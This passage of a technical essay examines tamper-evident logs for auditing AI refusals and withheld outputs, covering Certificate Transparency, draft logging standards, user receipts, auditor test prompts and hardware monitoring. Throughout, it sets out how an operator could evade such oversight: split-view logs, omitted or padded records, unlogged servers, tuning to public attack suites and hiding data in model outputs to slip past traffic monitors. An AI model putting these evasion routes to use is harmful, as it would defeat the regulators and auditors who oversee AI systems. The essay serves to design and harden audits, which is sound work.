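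Operators now usually sign the root together with the number of entries and publish both online. Independent organisations, called monitors, collect these signed roots, download the entries and recompute the tree. A monitor of the example service could do this without reading anyone's prompts, because it needs only the hash of each entry. The hashes come to 320 megabytes a month, which a university or nonprofit could easily handle.

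The company can still change any entry that no published root covers. If the example service published a root once a month, its staff would have up to a month to alter the records, while hourly roots would give them up to an hour. Someone also has to check the roots because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a logger who knows that nobody will audit a particular root can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Auditors can check a random sample, as long as the company can't predict which roots they will choose. If they check one root in ten, a company that tampers on 20 separate occasions has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping detection.

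### Two versions of one log

A dishonest company could keep two logs. It could show the regulator one that records request 4417 as blocked, and show the user who received the answer another that records the request as answered. Both logs would have valid signatures and pass their own inclusion and consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this attack, known as a split view, defeats the checks in their specification, which therefore has to treat each log as a trusted third party.

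The regulator and the user would discover the deception if they compared roots. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* describes how anyone with two different signed roots for the same period can publish them as proof of cheating. The company can't dismiss them as forgeries, because both carry its signature. If the two versions have different numbers of entries, the regulator can ask the company for a consistency proof between them, which it won't be able to produce.

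The regulator and the user may never be in contact. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a root pass it on to several auditors, at least one of them honest, who compare the roots they receive. Alternatively, outside organisations can act as witnesses. A witness keeps the last root it signed, asks for a consistency proof whenever the company presents a new root, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Users and auditors reject any root with too few witness signatures.

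A single witness can confirm only that it has not seen a conflicting version, so transparency.dev recommends requiring signatures from a minimum number of witnesses in a fixed group. The minimum has to be more than half the group. With ten witnesses and a minimum of five, a company could show one version to five witnesses and another version to the other five, and all ten could sign in good faith. With a minimum of seven, any two sets of signatures share at least four witnesses, so at least four would have to break their rules and sign both versions.

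Witnesses do not examine the contents of the entries. In transparency.dev's example, a witness to a log of device software could not tell whether the software was legitimate. Likewise, a witness to the example service's log would not know whether the service had blocked an output.

### Website certificates

The most widely used system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a certificate to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and almost any authority can issue one for any site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Engineers at Google then designed the logs, and *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) set out the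 original specification. Website owners can now search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

In September 2015, Google found one such certificate for google.com. SecurityWeek reported that it came from Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec. Symantec said its staff had issued it only for testing, then investigated and disclosed 23 such test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

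Symantec's first investigation had therefore found 23 of at least 2,645 certificates, less than 1%. Sleevi's account gives no sign that Symantec hid the rest deliberately, and Google criticised it for being unable to assess the scale of its own problem. An AI company that searches its own records for failed blocks could make the same mistake. The logs were useful even though they were incomplete. At the time, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and Sleevi thought that logging the others might have exposed the problem sooner. Google told Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016 and asked for an outside audit of whether Symantec had adequately protected its internal logs from tampering.

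Outsiders have also caught faulty logs. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer, calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log named Yeti 2022 and found that it did not match the root the operator had signed. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) traces the mismatch to a single flipped bit in one entry's hash, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The wrong root had already been signed, and finding an entry that matched the wrong hash would have meant breaking SHA-256. The operator therefore could not repair the log and had to retire it.

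*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, the operator had signed contradictory roots, which is also what a split view would look like. Ayer attributes all four to mistakes, such as using a real log's signing key for a test log. Contradictory roots therefore prove that a log is unreliable, but not that its operator meant to deceive anyone. An AI company caught with two versions of its log could plausibly blame a software fault, so an auditor would need to decide beforehand what happens to a company whose log fails, whatever the cause.

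### Why certificate authorities use the logs

An authority that issued a false certificate on purpose would prefer not to log it, but browsers would then reject the certificate. When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add it to the log. According to *Certificate Transparency*, part of the documentation for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Chrome blocks the connection if a publicly trusted certificate comes without such a timestamp. The user sees a full-page warning instead of the website.

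Browsers apply this rule even when the authority has made an honest mistake. According to SSLMate, a company that sells certificate monitoring, authorities issued more than 150,000 certificates with invalid timestamps in March 2023, and Chrome and Safari rejected them. Chrome's rules also require the authorities themselves to log every certificate from 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert, one of the largest authorities. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority altogether, as they gradually did with Symantec between 2016 and 2018.

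The browser accepts the promise without checking that the operator kept it. In six of the failures on Ayer's list, operators had promised to add certificates and never did. Valsorda notes that in newer systems, the user's software checks the inclusion proof itself.

When software does not require certificates to be logged, detecting unauthorized ones depends on luck. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina logged them, although most programs that connect to services of this kind do not require proof of logging. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) calls the discovery, which took about 18 months, "a lucky one". Cloudflare sells alerts for this problem,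 but its own system did not raise them for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and nobody at the company noticed the log entries until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025.

### Why a withheld output has no browser

Kamimura's draft standard proposes a similar log for AI refusals, but it would lack the enforcement that makes Certificate Transparency work. A false certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, and browsers can reject certificates that lack proof of logging. Withheld outputs never leave the company, so no outside program can catch the company if it leaves one out of the log or logs one that never existed. Pressure to keep the log has to come from a law, a contract or an auditor.

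Software could refuse to display any reply that lacked proof of logging. This would make it harder to release unlogged outputs, but the AI company usually writes the app that would do the checking. Users also wouldn't always want the check. Someone visiting a bank's website wants the browser to reject an impostor's certificate, but someone who has asked a chatbot for working malware wants the reply whether or not it was logged, and would use software that doesn't check.

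A second advantage of certificate logs is that anyone can read them. Google recognised the Symantec certificate as false because the log named google.com and Google knew it hadn't ordered one. Chromium doesn't let certificate authorities hide any part of a certificate, because attackers would use the same option. A chat service can't publish its users' prompts, so a public log of its blocks would consist mostly of hashes. Monitors could confirm that nobody had changed the entries, but they couldn't recognise a wrong one. Users could check only their own entries, and finding requests that the company left out would require evidence from outside the log.

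### Entries that were false from the start

A tamper-evident log proves that an entry has not changed since the company published a root that covers it, but like a single commitment, it does not prove that the entry was true. Haber and Stornetta similarly pointed out that if time passes between creating a document and time-stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document.

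They suggested narrowing this gap by making the time-stamp part of the event. A telephone exchange, for instance, could require data from the previous call before it connected the next one. A chat service could similarly withhold each reply until it had logged the filter's decision. The company would then have less time to invent a false entry, but it would still control the program that writes the log.

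Crosby and Wallach assume that the people who submit entries are separate from the logger and submit them correctly. They concede that a malicious client "could insert garbage". At an AI company, the same organisation runs the filter, writes the entries and keeps the log. If the example service had switched its filter off for the month while a script wrote "blocked" next to 200,000 requests, every inclusion and consistency proof would still be valid.

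## Recording every request and its outcome

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the company enters in it, so auditors also need rules about what the company must enter and when. If the example service logged only its blocks, the log would hold 200,000 entries, and an auditor could not tell how many other requests the filter should have stopped. Kamimura's draft instead has the company record every request as it arrives, before anyone knows the outcome, and add the outcome afterward. The draft defines what these records contain and relies on an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) for the log itself.

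### Signed statements and receipts

The IETF published SCITT in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the first of its two levels of standard. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea behind Certificate Transparency from website certificates to signed statements about any product. Their examples come from software, where a manufacturer might state which components a program contains and a researcher might later report a weakness in it. They compare registering a statement to having a document notarised:

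1. An issuer writes a statement and signs it.
2. The issuer sends it to a transparency service, which runs an append-only log.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the conditions it sets for accepting statements.
4. The service adds the statement to its log.
5. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement.

Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt without contacting the service. A SCITT service must add the statement to its log before it issues the receipt, whereas a certificate log may return only a promise to add the certificate. The SCITT receipt includes the inclusion proof.

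The issuer can sign a hash of the content instead of the content itself, so an AI company could register a record about a prompt without showing the prompt to the service. The service must also log its own registration policy, so auditors can look up the conditions that applied at the time. A regulator could use such a policy to require certain details by having the service reject records that lack them.

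Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a registered statement can be false and that issuers can choose which statements to register. They advise anyone who relies on signed statements to reject those without a receipt. A customer can follow this advice by declining to install a program that lacks a receipt, but nobody receives a withheld output, so nobody can reject it for lacking one.

The transparency service could be dishonest too, for instance by showing different logs to different people. Kamimura suggests registering records with several services, and acknowledges that the scheme offers no protection if the AI company and the transparency service collude. The draft does not require the transparency service to be independent of the company. If the example service ran its own log, its receipts would add little evidence beyond its own claims.

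### Four kinds of record

Version 04 of Kamimura's draft, dated 24 October 2026, is an individual submission, not an IETF standard, and expires on 27 April 2027. Kamimura works at the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan and knows of no implementation by anyone outside it. The organisation has published a proof of concept for a related specification but has not assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or audit has accepted evidence in this format, although *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026), the January version of the draft, described such evidence as "court-admissible documentation".

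The company creates an ATTEMPT record when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It then adds exactly one outcome: DENY, GENERATE or ERROR. Every record must contain its type, a unique identifier, the time and the identity of the AI system. The other fields depend on the type:

| Record | Meaning | Also required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Hash of the prompt; type of input | Hashes of attached images or audio; session; pseudonym for the user; model; content policy |
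| DENY | The system refused the request | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Risk category; risk score; reason; whether a human reviewer was involved |
| GENERATE | The system generated content | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the output |
| ERROR | The system failed for a technical reason | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Error code; description |

In Kamimura's example, an image generator receives a prompt with a picture attached and records an ATTEMPT. One second later it records a DENY for suspected non-consensual intimate imagery, with a risk score of 0.94. To check the refusal, an auditor verifies the signatures and receipts of both records, and confirms that the DENY contains the ATTEMPT's identifier and is not dated earlier than the ATTEMPT.

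A company can follow the draft and still disclose very little, because the fields for the model, the content policy and the risk category are optional. Kamimura's suggested categories range from child sexual abuse material to imitation of an artist's style, so an auditor with only the required fields could count 200,000 denials without learning how many involved serious harm.

The company is supposed to create the ATTEMPT record before the safety check so that it can't record only the requests that turned out well. Outsiders have trouble confirming this order because the company writes the timestamps itself. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that statements may not appear in the log in the order issuers made them. Kamimura suggests registering records once a day for the least demanding deployments. On that schedule, the example service, which receives about 333,000 requests a day, would know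 how each request had ended before registering its record.

The company could prove the order by waiting for the receipt for the ATTEMPT before running the filter, but this would delay every reply. Kamimura's most demanding deployment registers records within seconds, which leaves the company much less time to alter them. Even so, an automatic filter can decide in less than a second, so the company could still record the ATTEMPT after the decision.

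### The counting rule

If every request has exactly one outcome, the totals must satisfy

attempts = denials + generations + errors

For the example service, this gives

10,000,000 = 200,000 + 9,780,000 + 20,000

The transparency service would have to register 20,000,000 records a month. Even at two kilobytes for each record and its receipt, that is 40 gigabytes, which would cost a company of this size very little to store. Kamimura leaves checking the sum to auditors rather than to the service. The auditors must also match each outcome to its request, because two mistakes can cancel out. If request 1 has no outcome and request 2 has both a DENY and a GENERATE, the totals agree although both entries are wrong.

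Matching also handles requests that arrive just before the end of the month. The January version of the draft counted all attempts within a period and all outcomes up to the end of a grace period after it. The second count would include outcomes of requests that arrived during the grace period. At the example service's average rate, a one-minute grace period would produce about 230 surplus outcomes even if the company logged everything correctly. Version 04 drops this formula and requires one outcome for each ATTEMPT, with no fixed period.

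### Hiding 30,000 images

Suppose 30,000 of the example service's 9,780,000 answers contained harmful images that the filter should have stopped. The table shows what an auditor would count if the company tried to hide these answers in different ways.

| What the company does | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Total outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything correctly | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 9,780,000 | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
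| Leaves out the 30,000 outcomes | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 9,750,000 | 20,000 | 9,970,000 |
| Removes the attempts with their outcomes | 9,970,000 | 200,000 | 9,750,000 | 20,000 | 9,970,000 |
| Never records the requests | 9,970,000 | 200,000 | 9,750,000 | 20,000 | 9,970,000 |
| Records the images as denied | 10,000,000 | 230,000 | 9,750,000 | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |

**Leaving out the outcomes.** An auditor can detect this fraud at once with the counting rule and list the 30,000 attempts without an outcome. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as a crash or a request still waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura recommends that companies document how long outcomes can take, but sets no limit. Without one, a company could call a missing outcome "in progress" indefinitely. *100 Charges, Zero AI Logs* (2026), a post that presents a companion specification called CAP-SRP, gives a limit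 of 72 hours for requests sent to human reviewers.

A company that understands the rule could avoid leaving a gap by entering a false DENY for each image, as in the last row of the table. The totals would then balance, and the reported number of blocks would rise by 15%, making the filter look more effective than it was.

**Removing attempts and outcomes together.** If the company deletes both the attempt and the outcome of a request, the number of attempts still equals the number of outcomes. Kamimura acknowledges this in version 04 and says auditors can detect the removal only if the company has committed to the whole set of records, for example through the transparency service's log or a batch with a fixed number of events. Once a published root covers all 20,000,000 records, the company cannot remove 60,000 of them without failing a consistency check. But a company that registers its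 records once a day can still drop any pair from that day's batch before registering it.

In *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, a broader draft on records of automated decisions, Kamimura (2026) argues that deletion is a separate problem from alteration. An auditor may be able to show that the surviving records are unaltered but still be unable to tell whether a period without records had no events or had its records deleted.

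The company could also leave the log intact and mislead the auditor about its contents. Kamimura describes an "evidence pack", a bundle of records, receipts and public keys that a company prepares for a regulator. If the example service left the 30,000 pairs out of the bundle, every receipt inside would still be valid and the totals would still balance. The auditor therefore has to get the list of the company's records from the transparency service and compare it with the bundle.

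Numbering the records consecutively would make every missing record obvious. Kamimura instead recommends identifiers that combine the time with random digits, and suggests in the broader draft that these can help reveal gaps. A missing hour would be noticeable, because the example service receives about four requests a second. But the 30,000 images are only one request in 333, so if they were spread over the month, removing their records would leave no visible gap in the times.

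**Never recording the requests.** The company could send the 30,000 requests through a server that creates no records. The auditor would count the same totals as after a deletion, but the consistency checks would succeed because no root had covered the missing records. Nothing in Kamimura's format can reveal this fraud. The draft assumes an AI system that is "expected to log events" but may have bugs or be compromised, so the format is better suited to finding faults at an honest company than to detecting deception.

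### The missing record for withheld outputs

Kamimura's four records do not fit a request that an output filter blocks. The model generated content, which suggests a GENERATE record, but the service refused to deliver it, which suggests a DENY. The company is allowed to enter only one of them.

Suppose 140,000 of the example service's 200,000 blocks happened before the model produced any harmful content, and the other 60,000 came from an output filter. Under the counting rule, the company could log all of them as DENY and report 200,000 denials. The rule would also allow another company with identical traffic to log the 60,000 withheld outputs as GENERATE and report 140,000 denials.

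The January version defined a refusal as a decision that "results in no content being produced", which would exclude outputs that were generated and then withheld. Yet its DENY record had a field for the action taken, which could be set to QUARANTINE. Kamimura has since removed the definition's last clause and the field.

If the company chooses DENY, the record also has no field for a hash of the withheld output, whereas GENERATE has an optional one. Without the hash, a regulator who later asks what the filter stopped can't tell whether the text the company hands over is the original. An honest company also can't prove that it kept the right text.

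CAP-SRP, from Kamimura's own organisation, comes closer to what is needed. Version 1.1 includes a record called GEN_QUARANTINE for content that the system has generated but is holding back. This record contains a hash of the content, and the company must eventually add a second record showing whether it released or blocked the content. A separate rule requires the number of quarantined items to equal the number released plus the number blocked.

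CAP-SRP's handling of quarantined items still needs work. The main counting rule leaves out the record for released items, so an item that leaves quarantine needs another record before the totals balance. In the post's sample code, the quarantine record has a blank field that the company fills in after making its decision. The record's hash covers that field, so filling it in would break the hash chain.

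A simpler solution would be to add a fourth outcome, WITHHELD, for content that the model produced and a filter stopped. For one request to the example service, it might look like this:

```
event-type:         WITHHELD
event-id:           (unique identifier)
timestamp:          2026-11-12 14:03:46
issuer:             example-chat-service
attempt-id:         (identifier of the ATTEMPT)
output-commitment:  SHA-256(r, withheld output)
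filter-version:     output-filter-2.3
filter-score:       0.94
characters-sent:    0
```

In the commitment, *r* is again a long random number. An auditor can use the ATTEMPT's identifier to find the hash of the prompt and check that the company supplies the right prompt with the output. In a long conversation, the auditor would also need the earlier messages, so the session field in the ATTEMPT should also be required.

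The last line covers replies that the filter cut off partway. If the user had already received 600 characters, the company would have to enter 600, and an auditor would not count the request as fully blocked.

GENERATE would then mean that the service delivered the content, and the counting rule would become

attempts = denials + withheld outputs + generations + errors

10,000,000 = 140,000 + 60,000 + 9,780,000 + 20,000

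Kamimura's format lets companies add fields to a record but has only four record types, so adding WITHHELD would require changing the draft. Until then, a company could put the commitment and the other new fields into its DENY records. But an auditor could not insist on them unless a law, a contract or the transparency service's registration policy required them.

The new record would reveal changes to the withheld output only if the company made them after registering it. A company that wanted its filter to look more useful could refuse a harmless request, write something dangerous itself and commit to that as the withheld output. To make this harder, the company could commit to every output before the filter examined it, just as it creates the ATTEMPT before the safety check. The example service would then need at least 9,840,000 additional records a month. It would also have to finish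 each reply before checking it, so it could not stream replies in the ordinary way. Committing earlier would still not prove that the model wrote the text or that nobody received it.

When a request is blocked and a fallback model then answers it, the request has two outcomes, but the draft allows only one. The company would have to either create a second ATTEMPT for the fallback or leave the block out of the count. An auditor comparing two companies would need to know which method each had used.

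### Signed records of staged attacks

Kamimura's records cover ordinary traffic and keep its content hidden. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) instead proposes publishing the full results of staged attacks. It is also an individual draft, not an IETF standard. Version 02 appeared on 21 July 2026 and expires on 22 January 2027. Kamimura calls Sabey's proposal complementary but does not define how to combine the two formats.

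Sabey is concerned with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and with the systems that decide what those agents may do. Such a system might have to stop an agent from taking over an authority that belongs to another. Its operator runs a published set of attacks, each against a new, isolated copy of the system, and signs a document called a refusal digest. For each attack, the digest contains

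- a description of the attack and of the safeguard that should stop it,
- the result, either "refused" or "unexpected_pass",
- the exact error message that the system returned,
- the types of event that a successful attack would have caused,
- the complete ledger of events from the attempt.

One of Sabey's sample attacks attempts an illegal amendment. If it had succeeded, the ledger would contain an AmendmentRatified event. A reader can check the hashes and signatures offline and confirm that no such event is there. The isolated copy starts empty, so its ledger should contain everything that happened during the attempt. A chat service that handles millions of real requests has no comparable short list, so the absence of a recorded release would not prove that it blocked the output.

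A digest can be valid even if an attack succeeded. If the system refused 19 of 20 attacks, an honest operator would publish one unexpected_pass, and the signature and hashes would still be correct. Readers therefore have to compare the number of refusals with the number of attacks.

An operator could run the attacks once, on a day when every safeguard worked, and publish the same results every week. Sabey tries to prevent this with a seed, a 32-byte value that should be new for each run. The operator hashes the seed to calculate the identifiers used in each attack and the order of some steps. A reader repeats the calculation, and the identifiers will not match if the operator has attached an old ledger to a new seed.

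But the operator chooses the seed, so it could reuse an old seed with its old ledger. A reader who had kept the earlier digest would notice. Sabey recommends calculating each seed from the hash of the previous digest, which makes a repeated seed easy to detect and links the runs in a chain. Registering each digest with a SCITT service would also stop an operator from backdating a clean digest after an incident. If an outside auditor supplied the seed, the operator could not prepare the results in advance.

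Sabey keeps the attacks public and the same for every seed so that readers know exactly what the operator tested, but this also lets an operator tune its system to pass them. A chatbot may block a question and then answer it when asked again, so a digest for a chatbot would need many repetitions of each prompt. Publishing every failure in full could also mean publishing harmful outputs.

Refusal digests are also self-attested, meaning the operator runs the attacks and signs the results. The operator controls the system's signing keys, so the signatures show that the ledger came from someone with those keys, but not that anyone independent ran the test. A digest doesn't cover the system's behaviour between runs.

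It also doesn't identify the exact version of the software that the operator attacked. An operator could test a carefully configured copy while its customers used a version with a safeguard switched off. Sabey plans to address this in later versions by including a hash of the deployed software and having an independent party countersign the results.

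## Checking the log against evidence from outside it

A log can mislead an auditor even if nobody alters an entry. The company can leave out requests whose harmful outputs reached users, which is called omission. An example is the requests that produced the 30,000 images on the example service's unlogged server. The company can also pad the log by counting requests that no member of the public made, such as its testers' 150,000 prompts, as blocked misuse. In both cases, the log's totals still satisfy the counting rule.

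Kamimura's draft helps auditors detect fake log entries only if the company was careless in adding them. An auditor can spot an outcome with no matching ATTEMPT, which may be a fabrication, but there is no mismatch to find if the company invented both records. For requests that the company never logged, Kamimura refers to "external mechanisms" such as trusted hardware, but adds that these do not by themselves establish that every request is in the log.

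An auditor looking for omissions has to start with a request or output known from elsewhere and check whether the log has an entry for it. The auditor has to work in the other direction to find padding, starting with an entry and looking for the person who sent the request.

### Receipts for users

In Kamimura's scheme, the receipts go to the AI company, which stores them for later audits. A user whose request the company refuses gets nothing to check. If users received receipts too, they could look for their own entries in the log. This would work best if the company had to sign before it knew what the user wanted:

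1. The user's app sends a commitment to the prompt, which hides its content.
2. The service signs a receipt promising an entry for that commitment.
3. The app sends the prompt itself.
4. The service sends its answer or refusal, with a second receipt that lists the outcome and a hash of anything it delivered.

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) suggests that receipts should also show whether a second model took over, whether the response was incomplete and whether a safety intervention affected it. A user whose answer stopped halfway could then check whether the company had logged it as fully blocked.

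If the log has no entry for a receipt, the user has a signed promise that the company broke. Laurie and colleagues treat the same failure in a certificate log as evidence that the log is not working correctly. The cause may be innocent, since a service that signs a receipt before safely storing the record can lose the record in a crash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this problem in a system that issues receipts for individual policy decisions, but that system has no public log or witnesses.

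Only a small share of users need to check. If a share *q* of them do so at random and the company leaves out *m* requests, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

With 1% of users checking and 300 requests missing, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Google's Chrome browser already checks certificate receipts in this way. According to the mailing-list discussion *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, Chrome samples one receipt in 10,000, which has been enough to find missing entries, most recently in a log called Sabre 2025h1. At that rate, the example service would have a 95% chance of being caught if it left out 30,000 requests, but only a 3% chance if it left out 300.

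The formula assumes that people whose requests are missing from the log are as likely to check as everyone else, but they are probably less likely. Someone who asked for working malware and received it has no reason to report the failure. After a report, the company might repair the filter or close the account, and investigators would learn who had asked for malware. If only one in a million of the people who received the 30,000 harmful images checked their receipts, the chance of detection would fall to 3%, however many other users checked theirs. People harmed by an output, such as the women whose photos Grok altered, have good reason to complain, but they hold no receipt because someone else made the request.

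An app that picked receipts at random and checked them automatically would depend less on users' motives. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) described Google's plan to extend such checks from users who had chosen enhanced protection to everyone who had not opted out of Chrome's Safe Browsing. The app can run the check after the reply arrives, so it causes no delay. The app can also send just the hash of the entry, so the check doesn't have to reveal the prompt.

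The app should send that hash to an independent monitor that has a copy of the log, not to the AI company. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* rules out direct queries to certificate logs because they would reveal users' browsing history. An AI company already has its users' prompts, but it could learn from direct queries which users check the log, and then omit only the requests of users who don't.

A company can avoid issuing receipts for some requests by sending them through a server that doesn't produce them, because its own app probably won't require a receipt and a user who wants a harmful output probably won't ask for one. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that when an AI agent takes an action, the party that receives the action should sign the receipt. If an agent posted an image on a social network, the network could sign for it, and it may want a record even if the user who requested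 the image does not. But this method can't confirm that an output was blocked, because a blocked output never reaches anyone outside the company who could sign for it.

Receipts are weaker evidence against padding. An auditor could ask the people whose requests were logged as blocked to produce their receipts, but the company can issue receipts to its own testers, and real users who asked for something illegal may not reply.

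### Auditors' own prompts

Auditors can send prompts themselves instead of relying on users. They record the time, the prompt and the response, and later look for the matching entries in the log. The log is incomplete if an entry is missing and false if an entry gives the wrong outcome. For instance, if the auditor received a technical error and the log contains a DENY, the company has counted a failure as a block. With a log, the Reuters reporters could also have seen how many of their 24 unsuccessful prompts xAI counted as blocks.

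The auditor has to find the entries without telling the company which ones it is checking. Kamimura's ATTEMPT record contains a plain hash of the prompt, so an auditor with a copy of the log can hash the prompt and search for the result. Anyone else with access can test guesses about other people's prompts in the same way, so Kamimura suggests limiting who can query the log and how often. If the sender's app includes a random number in the hash, as in the four steps above, only the sender can find the entry. In either case, the auditor should wait until a published root covers the period before asking the company about a missing entry. Otherwise, the company could add the entry before publishing the root.

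The number of prompts needed depends on what the company leaves out. If it dropped 0.3% of all requests at random, about 1,000 prompts would give a 95% chance of finding a gap. A dishonest company is more likely to drop the requests that went wrong. Suppose the example service blocked 200,000 forbidden requests, let another 30,000 through and logged none of those 30,000. If the auditor's prompts were typical of these 230,000 requests, the chance that at least one of 22 would get through is

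1 − (200,000/230,000)²² ≈ 95%

An auditor can send the service forbidden requests and check whether the log records the ones the filter lets through. If the company leaves failures out of the log, those requests would have no entry. Prompts that the service blocks correctly provide no information about whether it logs its failures, so the auditor has to send enough prompts to see a failure. If the filter lets through one forbidden request in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

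The auditor may also have trouble proving to others what the system replied. Ordinary web encryption does not sign each message, so the company can claim that the auditor invented a reply. A receipt signed by the company would settle the dispute.

A company that recognises an auditor can log that auditor's requests faithfully and omit other people's. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that recognising tests may be difficult, but note that tests of a public product do not reveal deployments closed to the public. The auditor's prompts also cannot show whether the company padded the log, since they do not show who sent the other requests in it.

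### Counting traffic, computing and payments

An outsider could also measure how much work the service did and compare the total with the log. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that states could use to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

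Counting the replies that leave a data centre would be too crude to find the 30,000 hidden images, which make up 0.3% of the example service's monthly requests, or what it receives in a little over two hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise method, which puts a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the content passing through and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the company has to supply the original data to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to the auditor. Optical splitters let each side watch the device's signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

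The formula for receipts also applies to these challenges. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there is. If each hash covered one of the example service's replies, about 1,000 challenges would probably find one of the hidden images.

If a reply appears in the hashed traffic but not in the log, the log is incomplete. An output that the company logged as withheld but that appears in the traffic was released, provided that the filter runs inside the tapped building. If the filter runs elsewhere, outputs pass through the tapped cable before reaching it, so even blocked outputs would appear in the traffic. Logged requests that never passed through the cable suggest that the company padded the log with invented prompts, but a company can get around this check by sending those prompts from outside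 the building.

The simplest way to evade the device is to send data through another exit, so someone would have to guard the building and find any second data centre. A company could also hide messages in ordinary replies. Re-running a language model can give slightly different results, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would let a company hide about 0.1 bits per token even if an auditor re-ran the model. In a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A company could also fake hardware failures and send about one kilobit a day by choosing where each reply breaks off.

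These hidden channels matter more in a treaty between rival states than for a chat company trying to hide a high failure rate, because the company could more easily use a building the device doesn't monitor. Nobody has tested the device in hardware, although its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The company would also have to store everything the device had hashed for as long as an auditor might ask for it. For a chat service, that includes every user's prompts and replies.

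Power measurements can detect some kinds of hidden work but are poorly suited to finding requests left out of the log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of a single AI chip and recorded its normal operation, both answering prompts and idle. A detector built from these recordings then caught all 188 episodes in which the chip was secretly used to train a model between answers, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But answering an unlogged request is the same kind of work as answering a logged one, so this detector would treat it as normal.

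The operator can also contaminate the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no false alarms that would have revealed the problem. Usage counters built into the chip are no substitute because the operator controls the chip, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out.

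An auditor could instead add up the computing that all the logged requests should have needed and compare it with the total computing used. If the hidden images took as much computing as the average reply, both figures would have to be accurate to within 0.3% to reveal them. Baker and colleagues expect that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. This comparison could therefore expose a large unlogged service, but not 30,000 images spread over a month.

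Bills are easier to obtain. If customers' invoices add up to more requests than the log contains, the company has left some out. But many users have free accounts or pay a flat monthly fee, so nobody bills them by the request. Charges for computing don't show what the user received, because they can include hidden output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes how users pay for reasoning that the company does not show them. The company also calculates the figures on the bill. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three methods for auditing such figures and found that under one of them, a dishonest provider could exaggerate its token counts by an average of 1,469% without being detected.

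Payment records from a bank or card company are better evidence because the AI company does not produce them. They are most useful for detecting padding, since they can show that a blocked request came from an unrelated customer's paid account. A company could buy accounts for its own testers, but it would have to disguise who was paying. Employees may be an even better source, because whoever wrote a script to invent requests or set up a server that logs nothing could tell a regulator.

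### Harmful content found in circulation

When a harmful image or video turns up online, investigators can search the company's log for it. The result depends on whether the log contains a match and how the company recorded it:

| What the search finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A match with a withheld output | The output got out after all, or the model made something very similar for another user. |
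| A match with a delivered output | The filter missed it, but the company logged it correctly. |
| The company's watermark but no match | The company left it out of the log, or editing defeated the search. |
| No watermark and no match | It may have nothing to do with the company. |

Grok's public images would have suited such a search unusually well. If xAI had kept a searchable log that omitted 0.1% of them, about 20 of the 20,000 images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled would have had no entry.

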